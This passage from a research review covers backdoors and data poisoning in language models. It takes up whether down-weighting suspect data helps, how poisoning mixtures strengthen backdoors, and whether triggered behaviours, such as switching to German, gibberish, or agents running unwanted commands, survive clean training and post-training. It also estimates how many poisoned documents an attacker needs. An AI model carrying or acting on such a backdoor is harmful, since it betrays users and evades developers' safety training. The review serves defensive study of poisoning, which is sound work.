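The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which disappears when t and s add up to the whole trait. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, where any credit given to the task is a mistake. The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. Crediting a weak feature such as a name requires a larger change, so c is much larger than a. The solution for s, which Clarke and colleagues call L, is

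L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. It is this low because the student gives the task 30 times as much credit as the trigger. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the last term falls to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76. Even unlimited clean data would raise L only to 0.77, because the 0.3 term, c/n_p, depends only on the number of poisoned examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect on L.

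The formula explains the overall pattern better than it predicts numbers. For a dataset of fixed size with q = 1, it puts the peak at a poison share of about 50%, but the German experiments peaked at 30% and 35%. It also predicts that adding more examples of both kinds always strengthens the backdoor, but in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples and only 26% with 150,000 of each. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma learned from large amounts of poison alone. The regression has no batches or optimizer, but the German backdoor appeared with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, and not with plain gradient descent.

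### Judging examples in isolation

Clarke and colleagues did not test down-weighting, but their formula extends to it. In a weighted regression, a weight of w multiplies the poison's term, so 5,000 poisoned examples at weight 0.1 count as 500. With the same constants, this gives:

| Weight on the poison | L with no clean data | L with 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
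| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Giving the poison a weight of 0.1 cuts its effect in the mixture by about two-thirds, but the backdoor is still about eight times as strong as when the model trains on the full-weight poison alone. The weight has to fall to about 0.01 to cancel out the boost from the clean data.

Real training may not follow this arithmetic. In *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) also hold that an example with weight h should count as h copies. But they point out that multiplying a gradient by h usually differs from taking h steps, because the gradient changes after each step. They worry mainly about large weights. With small weights, how the poison is spread across batches may matter more. In the largest mixture, an average batch of 128 contains about six of the 5,000 poisoned examples, whatever their weight. If only 500 of them were kept,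 about half of the batches would contain none. If the poison must appear regularly to take effect, a weight of 0.1 could protect the student less than removing nine-tenths of the poison.

A developer might decide how much weight to give a suspect dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone. The German number lists would pass this test with a score of 0%, even if the developer knew the trigger, and would probably receive full weight. The test would be most misleading for poison that resembles the rest of the training data, because the mixture then supplies the contrast that the poison lacks on its own.

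Methods that score examples one at a time have a similar weakness. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "supermodular" for cases where a model can learn something only from a combination of examples, and notes that standard influence scores do not capture them. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. It proves that, in classifiers, similar examples with different labels help more together than their separate scores suggest, while similar examples with the same label are partly redundant. A poisoned list and a clean list are much like a pair with different labels. The new term improved predictions of what happens when a group of examples is missing, but the researchers tested this on small models and not on backdoors.

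The effect could also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of these specialized models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger while the others supply the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify each example's source before mixing the outputs, though they have not tested this.

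It is still unknown how common the effect is outside these experiments. The language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers constructed the poison themselves, and nearly all runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to that method. But when Clarke and colleagues trained every parameter of Gemma, the model learned the German backdoor in all nine runs, although in six it lost the backdoor during later passes through the same data.

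They did not test pretraining either. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues don't show whether the effect occurs there, because their poisoned examples openly contained the unwanted behavior, whereas the number lists had no German in them.

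## Do behaviors implanted by a few examples survive later training?

Most of the experiments so far tested for a backdoor as soon as the training on poisoned data ended. In practice, a model that acquires a backdoor during pretraining is usually trained on much more clean text and then goes through post-training before anyone uses it. Ordinary clean training weakens backdoors, often slowly. Training that contradicts the unwanted behavior weakens them much faster, even if the developer does not know the trigger. Some backdoors have survived full post-training, but in those experiments the models had usually been trained on thousands of poisoned documents, not a few hundred.

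### More clean text

Souly and colleagues tested how long the switch from English to German lasts. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model 1,000 batches before the end of its original training and trained it on five batches of only poisoned examples. They then finished the schedule with 995 clean batches, or about 2 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, which means that each tenfold increase in clean training lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points.

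We can't reliably extrapolate a curve from 995 batches to 100,000. The conditions also helped the backdoor last. The learning rate is lowest at the end of pretraining, so each clean batch changed the parameters only a little, and five fully poisoned batches contain 5,120 examples, far more than the few hundred documents that can implant a backdoor.

Training on clean batches weakened the backdoor and also made it more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. This mistake might have alerted a developer to the backdoor, but it soon became rare, declining faster than the backdoor did.

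The researchers also poisoned Pythia halfway through its original training, using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three backdoors started with a success rate of nearly 100%, but they faded at different speeds during further clean training. One faded faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 batches. Initial success rate and the speed of early decline are therefore poor guides to how long a backdoor will last. Three mixtures are too few to show what makes a backdoor durable.

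Models forget ordinary text in a similar pattern, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models once on a batch of new text and then resumed normal training. The share of the text's tokens that the models predicted correctly fell quickly and then leveled off, with larger models keeping a higher share. Part of that share comes from guessing, because models can predict many tokens in text they have never seen, and larger models guess better. *FOREVER* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned a series of tasks. The model's loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times as fast at the start of later training as it did afterwards.

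In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable a document became to a model because the model had trained on it. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted 7,814 documents. They held out a similar document for each one, and compared the new model with the official one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. For documents inserted during the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates, the increase in probability had fallen to at most 21% of its peak by the end of the stage. This is an upper limit because they measured each peak some time after the insertion, when part of the effect had probably faded.

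### Poison at the start or at the end

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and in some runs they put all the poisoned examples at the start. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same amount of harmless data had made little difference when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the run. The model kept training on new poisoned examples, which renewed the backdoor, and the last of them usually came shortly before training ended. A backdoor that survives dilution can therefore still disappear if training continues on harmless data after the poisoned examples stop.

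Poisoned examples were mostly ineffective at the start, and larger amounts worked much better at the end. The runs in which 20 poisoned examples worked at the start but not at the end were a narrow exception. In those runs, clean fine-tuning seems to have interfered more with learning the backdoor than with retaining it.

Those runs used a constant learning rate. When the researchers steadily lowered the rate during training, as developers often do, poisoned examples placed at the end became much less effective because each late example changed the parameters only slightly. Poisoned examples spread evenly through the run worked about as well as with a constant rate.

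An early example therefore has a larger immediate effect, but that effect has more time to fade. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, where the learning rate fell steadily to zero, these two influences nearly canceled out, so when a document appeared made little difference to the final model. They did not cancel out in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, where models memorized inserted texts best just after seeing the last copy and then began to forget them.

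### Training that corrects the behavior

General clean data doesn't train directly against the unwanted behavior, but post-training can. Souly and colleagues simulated this for the backdoor that makes a model answer in German. They wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. A developer could have written these examples without knowing the trigger, because they targeted the behavior.

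They first tried this on two GPT-3.5 models that had acquired the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. About 100 corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. They then tested the backdoored Pythia model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. After 2,000 corrective examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction training on 52,000 examples.

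A hundred corrective examples are very few compared with the 100,000 harmless ones in the Llama experiment, although the comparison is rough because the models and behaviors were different. Corrective examples may be more effective because each one lowers the probability of answering in German, which the backdoor depends on. The test was also easy because the researchers knew which behavior to correct. Ordinary post-training contains many refusals of harmful requests but few examples that would discourage a sudden switch to German or gibberish.

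Later work sometimes misreports these results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites Souly and colleagues as having shown that pretraining backdoors survive post-training. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate any attack that persists through realistic post-training, and the pretraining backdoor nearly vanished in their small simulation. Their finding that 250 documents are enough to implant a backdoor is about models that have only been pretrained.

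### Backdoors that survived post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) provided the first direct evidence that the effects of poisoned pretraining data can survive post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, first to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to prefer the better of two answers (preference training). Both stages included safety data.

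The researchers tested four behaviors and counted one as persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one:

| Behavior | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the user's prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favoring certain products or false facts | No | Yes |

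One would expect this if post-training mainly removes the behaviors it addresses. The safety data taught the models to refuse harmful requests but probably didn't discourage gibberish after a rare phrase. The failed backdoor's trigger often made the models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore have had little harmful behavior to remove.

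Gibberish was the most durable behavior. Some finished models produced it for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. It also clearly survived when the researchers reduced the share of poisoned data to 0.001%, or a million tokens. Even that share probably included thousands of poisoned documents, because they were short.

In an influential earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show unwanted behaviors after a trigger, then gave it safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, particularly for smaller models. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining.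 The experiment therefore shows that a well-learned backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not test whether a few pretraining documents can produce one that does.

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more demanding behavior, in which an agent runs a specific unwanted command when it encounters a trigger. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They ran each agent 32 times on every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once.

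They compared two kinds of trigger and two kinds of poisoned text. These are the results after all three stages for the more effective kind of text, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | Stronger trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Stronger trigger, a single try | Weaker trigger, at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
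| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense if an attacker has many chances and needs to succeed only once, but it raises the reported success rate. An agent that ran the command in 2% of independent tries would run it at least once in 32 tries about 48% of the time. The 92.7% result corresponds to running the command in about half of single tries, which is still a strong backdoor. With the less effective kind of text, the 4-billion-parameter models reached only 3.2% even with the stronger trigger, so the amount of poison alone did not determine whether the behavior lasted.

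Success rose with model size for both triggers. All the models trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so dilution cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also have learned it better in the first place. The measurements cannot separate these explanations because a pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format the tests use.

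The format also affects how post-training appears to change the success rate. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the stronger trigger, average success rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no poison. The models had probably already learned the association and could express it once clean examples taught them the format. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

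### How few documents are enough?

The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, so the 92.7% is not evidence about small numbers of examples. The researchers also trained one 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data. After post-training, it ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger. This run used the weaker trigger, and a comparable model with that trigger had reached only 20.0% at the 0.1% share, so the 1.4% should not be compared with the 92.7%.

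The low-share results come from one run each and show no consistent pattern. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents (0.8%) than with 2,500. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus of 40 billion tokens. The higher rate could mean that extra clean text weakens the backdoor, but it could also be chance, since repeated runs with that model and trigger at the 0.1% share had differed by a factor of about 30.

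None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced the command after post-training. Together, the runs covered all three model sizes and both triggers. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to implant gibberish, but this comparison exaggerates the difference between the behaviors. The poisoned documents for the agent averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for gibberish, so 250 gibberish documents are closer in total length to 2,500 agent documents than to 250. Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish before any post-training.

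The experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they also used 100 billion tokens and tested finished models. Gibberish output clearly survived at a poison share of 0.001%. With ten times as much poisoned text (0.01%), the agent's command appeared on only 0.8% of prompts. The models, triggers and measures of success differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a demanding behavior needs far more poison to last than a simple one. Pallakonda and colleagues found a similar difference in fine-tuning, where their agent needed about a thousand examples. It is unclear whether the models trained on 250 poisoned documents never learned the command or lost it during post-training.

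Even a backdoor that starts out perfect can lose most of its strength. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained software agents to run an unwanted command after a trigger, using about 2,300 pairs of poisoned and clean examples. All three models began with a success rate of 100%. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut this sharply, but reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks barely changed what was left:

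| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The one-point changes are meaningless because each figure is based on 100 test inputs. In another test, which placed the trigger earlier in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance. More of the same supervised training weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not eliminate it.

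Reinforcement learning changes behavior by rewarding or penalizing what the model does. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never runs the unwanted command, so it is never penalized for it. This would explain why the remaining success rates hardly moved, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it.

### Why backdoors outlast clean training and why they fade

Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to describe what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let the backdoor loss be low when the model reliably shows the unwanted behavior after the trigger. A step of plain gradient descent on clean data then changes that loss by about

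−η (g_b · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean examples. The product g_b · g_c is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they conflict and zero when they are at right angles.

For clean text that never contains the trigger, the product should usually be close to zero, so the backdoor should last. Corrective examples make the product negative, so every step on them raises the backdoor loss, which is why a hundred can have such a large effect. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning better if they were initially stronger and if their gradients were more compatible with those of the clean data.

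Later training can still weaken a backdoor when the product in the approximation averages zero, because a model uses largely the same parameters for triggered and ordinary inputs. Each clean batch contains different examples, so the updates vary somewhat at random, and over time this variation can disturb parameters that the backdoor relies on.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured this drift in models trained on an artificial language with known grammatical rules. They removed half the rules from the data and continued training. The models soon stopped using the removed rules in their own output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a text only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

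The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate. The adaptive optimizer Adam moves each parameter by roughly η at each step, regardless of the size of the gradient. If successive steps all go in the same direction, the parameter moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, the steps partly cancel out and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

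steady push: t = d/η

random drift: t = (d/η)²

For illustration, suppose that a parameter has to move by 0.01 before the behavior changes:

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The measurements matched these predictions. When Luo and colleagues changed the learning rate η, the time until the models stopped using the removed rules scaled with 1/η, and the time until they could no longer interpret them scaled with 1/η². To check that drift was the cause, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing against the removed rules once they were improbable enough. The models still lost the ability to interpret the rules on the same schedule.

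If backdoors behave in the same way, corrective examples steadily push the model away from the backdoor, while unrelated clean text weakens it mostly through drift. This would explain why the German switch faded so slowly at the end of Pythia's training, when the learning rate was low. However, it does not specifically predict a logarithmic decline, and Luo and colleagues did not study backdoors. The Llama backdoor also shows that harmless data can eventually remove an association that never appears in it, but it is unclear from the experiment whether drift or a weak steady push was the cause.

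Fine-tuning at a low learning rate should preserve more of what a model learned earlier. When updates consistently push toward a goal, the number of steps needed to reach it is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Random drift over that many steps is proportional to η√(1/η), or √η, so a quarter of the learning rate should cause half as much drift. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models forgot less of their English when they learned Spanish at a lower rate, even though they reached the same level in Spanish. Using a low learning rate to protect a model's abilities may therefore also protect its backdoors.

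Weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly toward zero at each training step, can speed up forgetting. Luo and colleagues found that it made their models forget the removed rules sooner, whereas pulling parameters toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the forgetting. *Don't Forget!* reports that weight decay tended to counteract the memorization of heavily repeated texts throughout Pythia's training.

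Post-training is short compared with pretraining, so the model has less time to drift. After Banaei and colleagues ran the full official post-training on their OLMo model, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained. They measured the probability the model assigned to the documents' text, not whether its behavior changed, and most of the documents had appeared only once. Still, the result makes it unlikely that ordinary post-training erases most of what a model learned earlier.

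A low success rate after corrective training may also overstate how much the model has forgotten. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then on English alone, and it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps of the English-only training. When they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately, but after longer training on English it relearned French much less easily. A backdoor whose success rate corrective examples have reduced to 0% might likewise return after a few new poisoned examples, unless enough further training has erased the association between the trigger and the behavior.

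## Does a smaller weight stop a model from learning an example?

Down-weighting a suspect text shrinks each of its contributions to training, but many small contributions can add up. Theory and experiments on classifiers suggest that a model that can fit all its training data, and trains for long enough, will learn a down-weighted example however small the weight. Language models usually train on each text only about once, so training may end before they learn the down-weighted ones. No published study appears to have directly tested whether a language model learns down-weighted poisoned data. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on the learning rate.

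### A fixed shift and a growing margin

Example weights matter most when a model can't fit all its data. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a straight line fitted to data that follows a curve. The line has to miss some points, and the weights influence which ones. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to get one wrong to get another right.

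To see what a weight does in such a network, consider a classifier that outputs a single number, positive for one label and negative for the other. An example's margin, m, is the size of that number, with a plus sign if the predicted label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A common loss for such classifiers is close to exp(−m) when m is large, and the loss that language models minimize in training behaves similarly. With a weight of w, it becomes

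w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

For weights below 1, ln w is negative, so the down-weighted example has the same loss as a full-weight example whose margin is larger by ln(1/w). The difference is 2.3 for a weight of 0.1 and 5.5 for a weight of 1/256.

The shift stays the same size during training, but the margins keep growing. Since exp(−m) never reaches zero, a classifier that already gets every example right can still lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. Doubling every output doesn't change any predicted label, so the labels depend only on how large the margins are relative to each other. A shift of 5.5 is large relative to a margin of 6 but small relative to a margin of 100.

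Margins grow slowly, however. For a single example, each training step on it (a visit) raises the margin by ηλw · exp(−m), where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly a step on the example changes the model's output for it. If the margin starts at zero, then after t visits it is about

m = ln(1 + ηλwt)

For illustration, let ηλ be 0.1:

| Visits | Margin at full weight | Margin at a weight of 1/256 | Second margin as a share of the first |
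|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 10,000,000 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 60% |

The gap between the margins settles at 5.5, while their ratio slowly approaches 100%. Both margins are positive throughout, so the model gets the down-weighted example right long before the weight stops mattering.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) gives a simpler reason why the weights stop mattering. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent with this kind of loss approaches the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. The extra copies lie in the same place as the original, so they do not move that boundary.

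### How long the delay lasts

The cost in training time is easiest to calculate for squared error, one of two losses covered by Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model that trains on one example, each visit multiplies the error by 1 − ηλw. After t visits, the remaining fraction of the error is about

exp(−ηλwt)

The weight and the number of visits appear only as a product, so an example with a weight of 0.1 needs ten times as many visits to reach the same error. This illustration uses ηλ = 0.01:

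| Weight | Error left after 100 visits | Error left after 1,000 visits | Visits needed to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | less than 0.01% | about 460 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | about 46,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | never |

A smaller positive weight therefore only delays learning. To prevent it, the developer has to set the weight to zero or stop training before the model learns the example.

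Every poisoned example trains the model on the same rule, so the model can get repeated training on a backdoor without seeing any text twice.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the effect of weights fades in real networks. They weighted two classes differently, in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained small models on artificial points in a plane and a convolutional network on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

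The image experiment measured the share of new pictures that the network labeled as dogs. Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights, but the differences then shrank, and after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relation between the two. The same was true of pictures of other animals and of vehicles, neither of which was in the training data. BERT showed the same pattern, as did image networks trained with the adaptive optimizer Adam.

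The networks also came to label individual pictures similarly. For each of 17 weight ratios, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among nine networks that differed only in their random seed. On average, 82% of the 17 votes gave a test picture the same label. Among networks with the same weights but different seeds, average agreement was 78%. Changing the weights thus seems to have mattered no more than changing the seed, although the comparison is uneven because a majority vote removes some of the random variation.

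In a variant closer to poisoning, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The weights still had little lasting effect as long as the network could fit the training data, including the wrong labels. But Byrd and Lipton gave the smaller weight to a whole class of thousands of pictures, and none of these experiments tested down-weighting a few suspect texts among millions of clean ones.

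The effect of the weights took far longer than a normal training run to fade. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 epochs to settle. The test accuracy of some image networks took up to 200 epochs to settle. In all the experiments, the models reached perfect training accuracy long before the weights stopped affecting their predictions on new inputs. A small weight can therefore limit how far an example influences other inputs, even after the model has learned it. This matters for backdoors, which have to work on prompts that were not in the training data.

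Removing examples had a more lasting effect than down-weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network labeled more new pictures as the other class, and adjusting the example weights to compensate did not restore the balance. Giving examples a weight of 0.1 is therefore not equivalent to deleting nine-tenths of them. But deleting nine-tenths of the examples of a backdoor may not stop the model from learning it either, because the model still trains on the remaining tenth at full weight.

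### Regularization and early stopping

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserves some of the weights' effect. The margin argument suggests why. The penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the margins stop growing too and the fixed shift remains important. Suppose that training on a single example minimizes

w · exp(−m) + 0.0005m²

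The margin then settles at about 5.2 for a weight of 1 and about 1.2 for a weight of 1/256. More training does not close this gap, but the smaller margin is positive, so the model still gets the example right.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not preserve the influence of the example weights. Byrd and Lipton attribute this to dropout not penalizing large parameters. The weights did keep some influence in a deeper image network that used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but lost it when the researchers removed the batch normalization. They could not fully explain this, because the network's last layer had large parameters even with batch normalization.

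Whether down-weighting stops a model from learning an example depends on the strength of the L2 penalty and the length of training, which developers usually choose for other reasons. A weight that works in one training run may fail in a longer one.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230 of 500, every network labeled roughly half of the test pictures as dogs, the true share. L2 regularization again preserved some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not. However, weighting did improve a neural network's predictions on a small artificial dataset with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other. Weights can therefore still have an effect in some settings where a network can fit its data.

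### What the proofs cover

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights change the speed of training but not its final result, under certain conditions. Their main result is for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate, with every weight between 1/M and M for some fixed number M. After t steps, the classifier's distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

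(ln n + D + M) / (γ ln t)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set that favors examples near the boundary. The weights affect only the top of this fraction, which stays fixed while ln t grows without limit, so the distance goes to zero whatever the weights are. But it may shrink very slowly. Halving the bound means doubling ln t, which takes a million steps instead of a thousand. The formula only gives an upper limit, so actual training could be faster.

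Xu and colleagues also proved a version for neural networks. If the network can separate the training data and the penalty on its parameters is close to zero, its smallest margin relative to the size of its parameters approaches the same maximum for any such example weights. The researchers expect the effect of weighting to fade even when a second model learns the example weights during training, because that model should eventually weight every example equally.

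Zhai and colleagues extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including methods that repeatedly give more weight to the examples with the highest loss. In their proof for linear models with more parameters than examples, every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights. If no input is a linear combination of the others, only one reachable set of parameters fits all the examples. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces the same model.

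They proved that the training error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a value above zero. The guarantee doesn't cover weights that shrink toward zero during training. They also showed that very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models in this respect, at least for squared error.

Zhai and colleagues' results on L2 regularization are more discouraging for down-weighting than Byrd and Lipton's experiments. With squared error, if a regularized network's training error falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of a network trained without example weights or a penalty by an amount on the order of √ε. The weights therefore make little difference unless the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. They illustrated this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits. With a penalty of 0.1, weighted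 and unweighted training still ended at the same parameters. Raising the penalty to 10 led to different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

These proofs assume unlimited training time, and the neural-network results of Zhai and colleagues also assume extremely wide networks whose behavior stays close to a linear model's. The proofs show that in these settings a small weight doesn't guarantee that a model will never learn an example, but they are weak evidence about training runs of ordinary length.

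### When weights have a lasting effect

Wang and colleagues object that the size of the model is not what makes weights ineffective. They attribute the problem to the loss function and propose one that falls more slowly at large margins, for instance as 1/m instead of exp(−m). With a weight of w, this loss becomes

w/m = 1/(m/w)

The weight now multiplies the margin by a constant factor instead of shifting it by a constant amount, so its effect does not fade as margins grow. In the simplest case, where two examples have equally long and unrelated inputs, the margin of the example with weight w settles at w^(1/3) times the other's, or about 16% for a weight of 1/256.

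In tests on imbalanced image data, networks trained with the new loss and suitable weights were up to 9% more accurate than networks trained with the usual loss and weights. But the linear classifiers in Wang and colleagues' theory still get every training example right. The weight only affects how far the boundary lies from each example, and so how the classifier labels similar inputs. With this loss, a model would still learn a down-weighted poisoned example, though the example might influence fewer new inputs. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which has the exponential tail that Wang and colleagues criticize.

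Example weights also have a lasting effect when training examples contradict each other. Vo trained models on points that form two interlocking crescents. A straight boundary cannot separate the crescents, and a linear classifier's boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A neural network could separate them, and its boundary was almost the same whatever the weights.

The same distinction separates backdoors from behaviors without a trigger. With k poisoned and c clean examples on inputs that the model treats alike, the push-back formula gave the unwanted behavior a probability of k/(k + c). A weight of w on the poison changes this to

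p = wk / (wk + c)

For illustration, take 250 poisoned examples and 2,250 clean ones:

| Weight on the poison | Probability of the behavior if it has no trigger | Probability after a trigger that clean data never contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | no effect from the poison |

A smaller weight permanently reduces a behavior that has no trigger, but for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data, any positive weight leads to the same result after enough training.

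Ordinary language is full of such contradictions because the same words can continue in many ways, so a language model cannot bring its loss on text down to zero. Weights may still fail to prevent backdoors, though. For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues split the data into a part that a boundary can separate and a part that it cannot. The weights permanently affect what the classifier learns from the contradictory part, but not the direction it learns from the separable part. If every text with the trigger shows the same behavior, the link between trigger and behavior resembles the separable part, however unpredictable the rest of the language is. No one has proved that the result extends to language models.

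### Models that see most text once

The classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs, which gave them time to make up for a small weight. A language model in pretraining usually gets about one epoch, so it sees each poisoned example about once. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents implanted a backdoor and 100 did not. If weight and count were perfectly interchangeable, giving each of the 250 documents a weight of 0.4 would be equivalent to training on 100, and the backdoor would fail.

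Down-weighting would be a real defense, but an attacker could overcome it with more poisoned documents. Matching the effect of 250 documents at full weight would take 625 at a weight of 0.4 and 2,500 at a weight of 0.1. Adding clean data would not raise these numbers further if the required count stays constant.

Repeated passes during fine-tuning can make up for a smaller weight. Clarke and colleagues made ten passes through their number lists. At a weight of 0.1, those would add up to one pass at full weight by the same arithmetic. A developer who down-weights suspect examples and then trains for more epochs to improve the model could cancel out the protection.

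### Learning rates as a substitute for weights

The closest measurement comes from the fine-tuning runs in which GPT-3.5 learned to switch to German. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate through a multiplier in OpenAI's service. The attack success rate exceeded 80% with 20 poisoned examples when the multiplier was 16, but took 90 poisoned examples to reach that level when it was 1.

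In plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by 16 shrinks the step from each poisoned example by as much as a weight of 1/16 would. If the steps simply added up, the required number of poisoned examples would have risen 16-fold, from 20 to 320. It rose only 4.5-fold. Assuming a power law between the two settings, the exponent is ln 4.5 / ln 16, or 0.54, which gives

poison count needed ∝ w^(−0.54)

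This rule would make down-weighting much less effective than the simple arithmetic suggests:

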